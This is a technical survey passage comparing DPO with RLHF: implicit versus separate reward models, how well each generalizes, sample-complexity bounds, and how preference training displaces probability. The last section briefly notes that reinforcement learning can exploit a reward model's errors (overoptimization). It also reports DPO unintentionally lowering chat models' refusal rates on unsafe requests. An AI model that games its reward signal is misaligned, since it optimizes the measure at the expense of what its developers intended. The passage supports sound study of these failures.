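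A policy with one parameter is far simpler than a language model, and the general theory of Gopalan and colleagues assumes a large β, while developers usually use a small one. Their fix, AuxDPO, is also a direct method. During training, it gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The base model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%.

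A reward model can also be too limited. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens in each combination, assuming unlimited data. "Online DPO" here means DPO on fresh answers with new labels.

| Which network is too limited | Which method gives the better policy |
|---|---|
| Neither | They are equal |
| Only the policy | RLHF is as good or better, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| Only the reward model | DPO is as good or better |
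| Both, with the same expressive power | They are equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| Both, with different expressive power | Either can win |

Both of the middle cases come from one example. Answers A and B are equally good, C is bad, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. First, suppose the policy is restricted so that C's log-probability always changes by the average of the changes in A's and B's. The labels show A and B as tied. DPO fits this tie by keeping A and B equally likely, and the restriction then keeps C equally likely too, so the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reproduce the labels, so it can make C much rarer by raising A and lowering B, for instance to reach 87% for A, 2% for B and 12% for C.

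If the restriction instead applies to the reward model, so that C's score is always the average of A's and B's, the best fit gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no score differences to learn from, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum. Putting the reward inside the policy therefore helps when the reward model is weaker than the policy.

It is unclear which of these cases real training resembles. InstructGPT trained a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of only 6 billion, so the reward model looks weak. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy chooses one token at a time, and its probability for each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to write them. They therefore expect a policy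 to fall short before a reward model of the same size does.

Experiments tested these cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. As the theory predicts, RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weak, and online DPO beat RLHF when the reward model was weak. Because the models were small and deliberately weakened, the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

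Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win in the 2023 film-review experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true classifier as its reward.

### How many comparisons each method needs

Many public datasets have only one label for each pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's ideal solution then no longer depends on the reference policy. Whatever the value of β, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, because there are no opposing labels to counteract this.

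In practice, early stopping and similar limits on training keep the policy near its starting point. The derivation of DPO doesn't include these limits, so the model a developer gets may be only loosely related to the RLHF optimum. The score gaps of a reward model trained on the same pairs can also grow without bound, but the developer can clip the scores, and the KL penalty still applies during policy training.

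Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, ask how fast each method improves with more data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d*_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities are, apart from normalization, a weighted sum of *d*_P features. They measure how far the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the best possible. Both methods lose something to the KL penalty. The remaining shortfall, with *n* comparisons, is roughly

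$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

RLHF uses the comparisons only to fit the reward model, so its shortfall depends on the complexity of the reward, while DPO uses them to fit the policy, so its shortfall depends on the complexity of the policy. If the reward and the policy each have 100 features and β = 0.1, then, ignoring constant factors, the shortfall with 1,000 comparisons is 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. The two are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and at 100,000 DPO's shortfall is smaller, at 0.01 against 0.03. If the policy needs 1,000 features instead of 100, DPO doesn't match RLHF until there are a million comparisons.

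DPO's advantage with large datasets partly depends on holding β fixed. A small β increases its statistical error, while a large β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy than is ideal. With the β that best balances these effects, DPO's shortfall is about √(*d*_P/*n*), which differs from RLHF's only in the number of features. Nika and colleagues think the two methods could need similar numbers of features for single answers. In tasks with many dependent steps, they expect the reward to be simpler than the policy, which favours RLHF.

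They remark that language models usually have fewer comparisons than features, and that RLHF has the smaller bound in that case. But rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, and both bounds then exceed 1 at typical values of β, so neither gives much information about the actual shortfall.

They also found that DPO has an advantage when no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink the corresponding error by lowering β as the dataset grows, as long as the policy can still represent the optimum. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for weak reward models.

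The two methods can need different amounts of data even when they have the same number of features. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the model writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only *k* of *d* features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its error with *n* comparisons is at most about √(*k* log *d*/*n*). A DPO policy has to choose the first token based on what may follow it, so its target also depends on the reference policy's behavior and involves nearly all *d* features. Its error is at least about *d*/*n*. With 2,000 comparisons and 1,000 features, 5 of which affect the first token's reward, these bounds are about 0.13 for the reward model and 0.5 for DPO.

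This is a concrete version of the suggestion by Swamy and colleagues that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. But in the same example, the two expressions meet at about 29,000 comparisons, beyond which they no longer show an advantage for the reward model. The result also relies on a training penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, which the standard reward model loss does not have. When Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, without setting up a sparse reward, the separate reward model did outperform the unified method as the data became scarcer.

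### Objections to the shared objective

Some criticisms of DPO also apply to RLHF. Yang and colleagues' claim that the two methods can differ depends on a fifth condition, which requires the optimal policy to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the careless rice answer as the careful one, and the careful answer's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy is still about 14 times as likely to write the careless answer.

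The equations of Yang and colleagues don't support their claim that the methods differ in such a case. The factor of 14 is RLHF's optimum, and when labels follow Bradley–Terry, the same factor minimizes the DPO loss. Both methods leave the careless answer more probable because both are defined relative to a poor reference policy. Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that makes the chosen answer the more probable one, but this changes the objective rather than restoring the equivalence.

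Hu and colleagues start from prompts on which the reference policy is already ideal, meaning that its probabilities match people's preferences, so an answer people prefer two to one is twice as likely as the alternative. They prove that if DPO, or any of a broad family of similar losses, improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy does badly, it must make the policy worse on some prompts where the reference policy is ideal. The DPO loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and moving the policy can nearly always lower the loss further.

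Suppose the ideal probabilities of three answers are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference policy already has them. DPO with β = 1 changes the policy's probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%. With β = 0.1, the first answer gets more than 99.9%. RLHF with an accurate reward model would do the same, since it has the same optimum. Whether this is harmful depends on the prompt. Someone who asks how long rice keeps wants the best answer every time, but a policy that always suggests the most popular baby name loses useful variety.

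Hu and colleagues propose a replacement called EXPO, for explicit preference optimization, which gives up the link to RLHF. One version minimizes

$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)+\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}\;-\;\lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

averaged over the data, where *y* in the second term is an answer sampled from the reference policy and λ sets the weight of that term. The first term matches the policy's probabilities to people's preferences, and the second keeps the policy likely to write what the reference policy writes. A second version trains the preference that the policy's probabilities imply towards a weighted average of the label and the reference policy's own preference. Neither version has a reward model, so EXPO is a direct preference method too.

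In simulations with three answers, EXPO preserved the policy on the good prompt and improved it on the bad one, while DPO could not do both. On Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons, GPT-4 judged a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters the winner more often after EXPO than after DPO. However, the ideal itself suits long texts poorly. If 88% of people prefer a detailed answer to a one-line answer, EXPO's first term is lowest when the policy is about seven times as likely to write that exact detailed answer as the one-line answer, even though every additional token normally makes an exact text less likely.

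## How well each kind of reward judges new answers

A separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward can learn from the same preference pairs, so researchers can compare them directly by how accurately each ranks unseen pairs. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Two scores from one network

A language model turns a text into a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. To predict the next token, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

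In a separate reward model, a single list of weights *u*, called a linear head, replaces this matrix. The reward is the product of *u* and the hidden state *h* at the end of the answer. The implicit reward keeps the matrix and compares the probability of every token in the answer with its probability under the reference policy:

$$r_{\text{separate}}(x,y)=u\cdot h_{x,y}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k|x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x,y_{<k})}$$

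With a hidden state of 2,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the linear head has 2,000 weights and the output matrix has 100 million. The rest of the network can start out identical, and both rewards can be trained on the same data with the same Bradley–Terry loss. A comparison of the two can therefore isolate the effect of where the reward is stored, which few comparisons of finished policies do.

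### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) systematically compared the two kinds of reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. In each run, they trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on unseen pairs from that dataset and from five others.

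On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

A new dataset usually brings both new prompts and a new style of answer, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both. For new answers, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write fresh answers and GPT-4 compare them. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests. The second test is closer to training, because a policy's answers change as it learns.

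A difference of a few points can matter a good deal if the reward is then used to choose training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which the policy answers new prompts, a reward is used to pick pairs of answers, and the policy trains on those pairs. The scores are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Reward that picked the pairs | Before training | After ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
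|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with the separate reward model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. The loss and the prompts were the same, so the choice of reward probably caused the difference. But the policy was a single model with 2 billion parameters, and all its win rates were low.

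### Is checking simpler than writing?

Checking a finished sudoku is much quicker than solving one. Computer scientists call this kind of difference a generation–verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for why training a reward model first gives better results is based on it.

A reward model usually has the same architecture as the policy, so it can express much the same rewards. In theory, the two methods should therefore give the same policy. To find out why they don't, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. The separate reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared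 the finished policies' summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

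The two-pass run controls for extra training. It took as many steps as DPO followed by online DPO, but finished 7 points lower. Although the reward model had no other preference data, it learned more from the human comparisons than the policy did.

Like Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues argue that the policy has more to learn, because the probability of each token depends on everything that might follow it. For a reward *r*, with β set to 1 and no reference policy, the best policy chooses each token *a* after the text so far, *s*, with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where

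$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ that begins with }s,a}\exp\big(r(y)\big)$$

The sum covers every complete answer that starts this way. The policy follows directly from *Q*, but computing *Q* from the reward requires solving a planning problem. The policy can therefore be much harder to learn than the reward, even though the two contain the same information.

The argument also depends on the assumption that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Many experiments support this assumption. If it holds, the reward model needs fewer comparisons to find a simple reward than DPO needs to choose among all possible policies.

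Two results suggest that scoring summaries is simpler than writing them. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 25 summaries of each post, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best summary about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. A small policy also gained nothing from a larger reward model.

If the explanation is right, the advantage of the separate reward model should disappear on tasks where scoring is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which leaves almost nothing to plan. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and adding online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model never sees. To score a summary accurately, a network would need to know the reference, and then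 it could write it out. The score stayed about the same, at 0.354 before online DPO and 0.352 after.

Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised win rates by only about half a point, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from having more samples. It also didn't depend on varied comparisons, since online DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% when all the comparisons came from the policy's own starting model, with labels from GPT-4o.

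Swamy and colleagues then tested the rewards themselves on unseen human comparisons, measuring likelihood, the probability that a score gives to the label people chose. At 1.4 billion parameters, the likelihood was 0.593 for the separate reward model, 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward, and 0.567 for a policy trained without a reference model.

These numbers are hard to interpret as measures of ranking ability. Halving all of a model's rewards changes the likelihood but not the rankings, and the implicit rewards here had a small β. The separate reward model was also trained with ten times the learning rate. A fairer test is to use each reward to pick the best of 25 new summaries, which depends only on the ranking. The separate reward model also did better on this test, at both sizes.

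Swamy and colleagues put this down to the same cause, that an implicit reward has to learn something as complex as a policy.

### Verifying without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can rank answers perfectly through its implicit reward and still be almost unable to write a correct one.

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect answer. But the total probability of a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

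With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new policy solves it about once in 45 million. The new policy would be useless for solving the problem, but it judges answers without error because the implicit reward depends only on the change in an answer's probability.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing connection, but nobody knows a fast method that finds such a route in every network. They generated 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples with ten points each. In each example, the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected answer was an invalid one. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B.

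| | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct routes written | – | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the separate one. The same policy failed to write a valid route for any network in the training or test sets. Other learning rates, values of β and network sizes gave similar results.

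### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to the words in an answer. For example, a question might have four possible one-word answers, "yes", "certainly", "no" and "never", each with a probability of 25% under the reference policy. The training data contain only the pair in which "yes" beats "no".

Suppose that training changes only the last layer of each network. Training then raises the policy's score for "yes" before the softmax and lowers its score for "no". If each score moves by 1, "yes" ends up with a probability of 53% and "no" with 7%. The scores of "certainly" and "never" stay the same, but their probabilities both fall to 20% because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The policy has learned to prefer "yes" to "no", but it doesn't rank "certainly" above "never" because their implicit rewards are equal.

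A separate reward model reads the hidden state instead. After a training step on one pair, the reward of any new answer changes in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot\big(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Pretraining has usually given "certainly" a hidden state similar to that of "yes", so training a separate reward model to score "yes" higher also raises its score for "certainly". Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of unseen words, regardless of the hidden states. A separate reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the hidden states reflect meaning.

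On longer answers, the implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing. For these answers, each training step changes a new answer's reward by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Matching tokens raise the reward if their contexts are similar. Different tokens can lower it, especially when each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. A step that rewards "yes" can therefore lower the reward of an answer that uses "certainly".

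To test whether this happens when the whole network is trained, Razin and colleagues took 80 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The chosen answers all expressed agreement (such as "In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreement (such as "My judgement: no"). Both rewards ranked these answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers, using phrases like "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. On new prompts with the reworded answers, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward was right only 1.9% of the time.

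The experiment is an extreme case. It had only two reworded answers of each kind, so wrong scores for a few phrases were enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The separate reward model also only had to recognize agreement, because the agreeing answer was always preferred.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also attributes the problem to the softmax, but for a different reason: learning through token probabilities is inefficient when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. Removing the logarithm and the softmax from the DPO formula made the implicit reward more effective. But the resulting score is not the logarithm of a probability ratio, so the derivation that ties DPO's reward to its policy no longer applies.

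### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues also ran a larger test on ordinary preference data, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with three random seeds each. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions.

They then tested each reward on pairs from the same dataset, on pairs that differed from those mainly in wording, and on pairs from another subject. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat answers or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracy over all models and seeds. RewardBench is another collection of test pairs.

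| Trained on | Tested on | Kind of change | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | None | **75.2%** | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | Wording | **68.7%** | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | Wording | **64.5%** | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | Wording | **66.2%** | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | Subject | 51.3% | **73.7%** |
| Chat | RewardMATH | Subject | 59.4% | 59.3% |
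| Chat | RewardBench code | Subject | 75.4% | **83.0%** |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | None | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | Wording | **98.8%** | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat | Subject | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat, paraphrased | Subject | **46.7%** | 43.3% |
| Mathematics | Chat, in French | Subject | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat, in Spanish | Subject | **48.5%** | 46.2% |
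| Mathematics | RewardBench code | Subject | 60.4% | **74.0%** |

The separate reward model did better whenever the wording changed. On paraphrased chat, it beat the implicit reward for every model and seed. When it was trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, it was still right almost 99% of the time, while the implicit reward's accuracy dropped to about chance.

When the test subject differed from the training subject, the result often reversed and the implicit reward did better. After training on chat, it averaged 72.0% across the mathematics and code tests, against 62.1% for the separate reward model. It also did better on code after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics gave neither reward a useful basis for judging chat, since both scored below 50% on all four chat tests.

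Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward does well on new subjects. Oddly, on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, it was right 73.7% of the time after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. So training on a subject can leave an implicit reward worse at judging that subject than training on chat does. This fits the idea that the implicit reward picks up the wording of its training answers, but that idea doesn't explain why it did so well after training on chat.

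These results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found the two rewards about equally accurate and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on chat. Razin and colleagues suggest that even unseen pairs from the same dataset partly test a change of wording, because they express similar content in different words. The length of training may matter too. Razin and colleagues trained their models on a small dataset for five passes, until the models ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues used one pass for the separate reward model and two for DPO, which leaves less opportunity to memorize particular phrases.

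Razin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rule out two simpler causes. The implicit reward depends on the hidden state at every token, while the separate reward model uses only the last one. They therefore trained a separate reward model on the average of all the hidden states. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference policy. The pattern stayed the same in both cases. It also stayed broadly the same when they replaced the linear head with a model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" about an answer's quality.

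### Whether both explanations can hold

The two explanations mostly concern different things. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why the final policy writes better answers after training with a separate reward model, while Razin and colleagues try to explain why that reward model ranks answers more accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may still account for the difference between final policies. The only real conflict is over ranking, because Swamy and colleagues also attribute the difference in accuracy to the difficulty of learning a policy.

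The proof by Razin and colleagues doesn't settle this conflict, because it shows that a policy can rank answers well and write bad ones, but not that such a policy is easy to learn. To assign the right probability to each token, the policy in the proof must account for how likely the answer is to be correct after that token. Computing that likelihood requires the same kind of sum over continuations that makes *Q* hard to learn. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is better evidence, because ordinary training did find an accurate implicit reward from 1,000 comparisons, though it covers only one artificial task.

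The two special summarization tasks help distinguish between the explanations. The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations. ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches, so a judge that relies on exact words should do fine on that task.

The result for two-word summaries fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation better. Reliance on wording should be at least as harmful in very short answers as in longer ones, and the proof about unseen words is about single-token answers. If this reliance were the main reason that DPO's policies are worse, a separate reward model should have helped with two-word summaries too, but it added only 1.3 points. Measuring how accurately both rewards rank two-word summaries would test this more directly.

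Both explanations may well be right. The iterative experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that a more accurate judge leads to a better policy even when the loss and the prompts stay the same. Reliance on wording can explain part of that difference in accuracy, and the simpler search for a policy can add to the benefit.

### Distilling a separate reward model into the policy

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* adds measurements from 2026, in a setting where the true preferences are known. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and labeled Anthropic's dialogue data with its scores, which they treated as the true preferences. They then trained a separate preference model and an implicit one from the same Pythia checkpoints, with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. These two models were more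 closely matched than those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues or Swamy and colleagues, where the learning rates differed.

The separate model's preference probabilities were closer to the "true" ones than the unified model's were. It also picked the best and worst of a set of new answers more accurately, for every set size from 2 to 16. However, the "true" probabilities themselves came from a separate reward model, which may favour a judge of the same design.

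The paper offers a statistical reason for the difference. The error of a preference model that learns from *n* comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different preference functions the model could represent. An implicit reward, with its much larger output layer, can represent more of them, so its limit is looser. To check this, the researchers flipped training labels at random. The implicit model memorized them completely, while the separate model stayed at the level of guessing. A looser upper limit doesn't prove that the actual error is larger, but the memorization test does show that an implicit reward is more prone to learn noise.

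The researchers then used the separate model to improve DPO, in a method called DP3O. Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain. DP3O replaces the label with a mixture of the label and the separate model's estimate. If the separate model estimates a 70% chance that the chosen answer is preferred, and the label and estimate have equal weight, the policy trains towards 85% instead of 100%. The policy does not need to generate new answers during training.

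The next table gives average win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against the fine-tuned model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers. For two of the columns, the researchers deliberately flipped some of the labels.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
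| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O scored almost 5 points below iterative DPO, although the paper calls the two comparable. With many wrong labels, iterative DPO fell well below ordinary DPO. It treats the separate reward model's choices of winners and losers as certain, so an unreliable reward model does more damage with every round. DP3O keeps the uncertainty in its judgments and was less affected by the wrong labels. A separate reward model is therefore an advantage only when the labels are good enough to train it.

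When the researchers used an implicit model for the estimates, the resulting policy was worse, which again suggests that the separate model judges answers better. But DP3O also made the policy's own implicit reward more accurate than DPO did by training on the raw labels. At least part of the implicit reward's weakness therefore comes from how DPO trains it, not from keeping the reward inside the policy.

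## How preference training can damage a model's abilities

Preference training can make a model worse at some tasks, and the risks depend partly on the design. A direct preference method can lower the probability of good answers along with bad ones. Reinforcement learning can exploit the errors of a separate reward model, and direct methods have a version of that problem too.

### Why both answers can become less likely

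For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. We can compare two policies that training with β = 0.1 might produce from the same reference policy.

| | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −40 | −45 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −35 | −60 | 0.13 |
| Policy B | −60 | −85 | 0.13 |

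Policy A is about 150 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen answer, and policy B is about 500 million times less likely to. Their losses are equal because the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one has grown by 20 in both cases. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that policy B took from these two answers has gone to other answers, and the loss for this pair doesn't control which ones.

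Some fall in the chosen answers' probability is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers are roughly a sample of what the reference policy writes. The average log ratio over such a sample is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. In the earlier example with three answers about rice, even the optimal policy's log ratios (−1.03, −0.03 and 0.97) average −0.33 when weighted by the reference probabilities.

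*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that win rates for summaries first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and dropped only after the probability of those answers had fallen past a certain point. A lower probability for the chosen answer therefore does not prove damage, and the harm depends on what the model writes instead.

### Likelihood displacement

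*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. The paper describes the displacement as benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, they ran DPO on a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

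| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

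When the chosen and rejected words were opposites, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which is harmless. When they were similar in meaning, much of it went to words that mean the opposite.

The cause is in the rows of the output matrix, which the model multiplies by its hidden state to score each word. In a simplified example, each row has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how much it refers to time. "Yes" might have the row (−2, 0), "No" (2, 0) and "Never" (3, 2). To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" row minus the "Never" row, which is (−1, −2). Because "Never" is the more negative word, this direction leads away from negative words in general.

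A step of half that length raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3.5. If the model started with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", it ends with about 53%, 46% and 0.3%. The loss has improved because "No" is now about 200 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but "Yes" is also more than four times as likely as before.

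For longer answers, Razin and colleagues show that the hidden states matter as well. They derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement:

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

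They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the preference labels favoured refusal over compliance. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal to another moved it away from refusals, even though it had written both answers itself.

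The result shows how badly DPO can fail on pairs that are too similar, but not how often this happens in practice. Razin and colleagues note that direct methods have improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that displacement is often benign in those models.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also come from the way a softmax responds when training pushes a word down. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a rejected token changes the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so likely tokens gain the most. Here is one large step of this kind, applied to an unlikely token:

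| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | +0.70 | 80.3% |
| Second | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| Third | 9% | +0.09 | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token had a probability of only 1% before training, but the most likely token gained ten percentage points, nearly all of them from the two tokens that training wasn't meant to change. If one of those two began a good answer, that answer is now less likely too.

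The upward push on a chosen token fades as its probability approaches 100%, but the downward push on a rejected token doesn't fade as its probability approaches zero. Only the weight that DPO gives to the whole pair can reduce the downward push. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is often true of answers written by people or other models.

Ren and Sutherland studied where the lost probability goes in small Pythia and Qwen models. They tracked the probability of chosen and rejected answers to 500 prompts, along with rewordings, answers to other questions and random sentences. Every kind of answer they tracked became less likely during DPO. They also recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answers. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison,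 supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves only from −130 to −90.

DPO therefore made the models more confident in what they already tended to write, whether or not people preferred it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains why some models start repeating phrases after long DPO training.

Later papers also attribute squeezing to the push on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that handle images and text to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already distinguish from good ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the push grows fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. To reduce squeezing, it uses an existing training method that avoids those directions.

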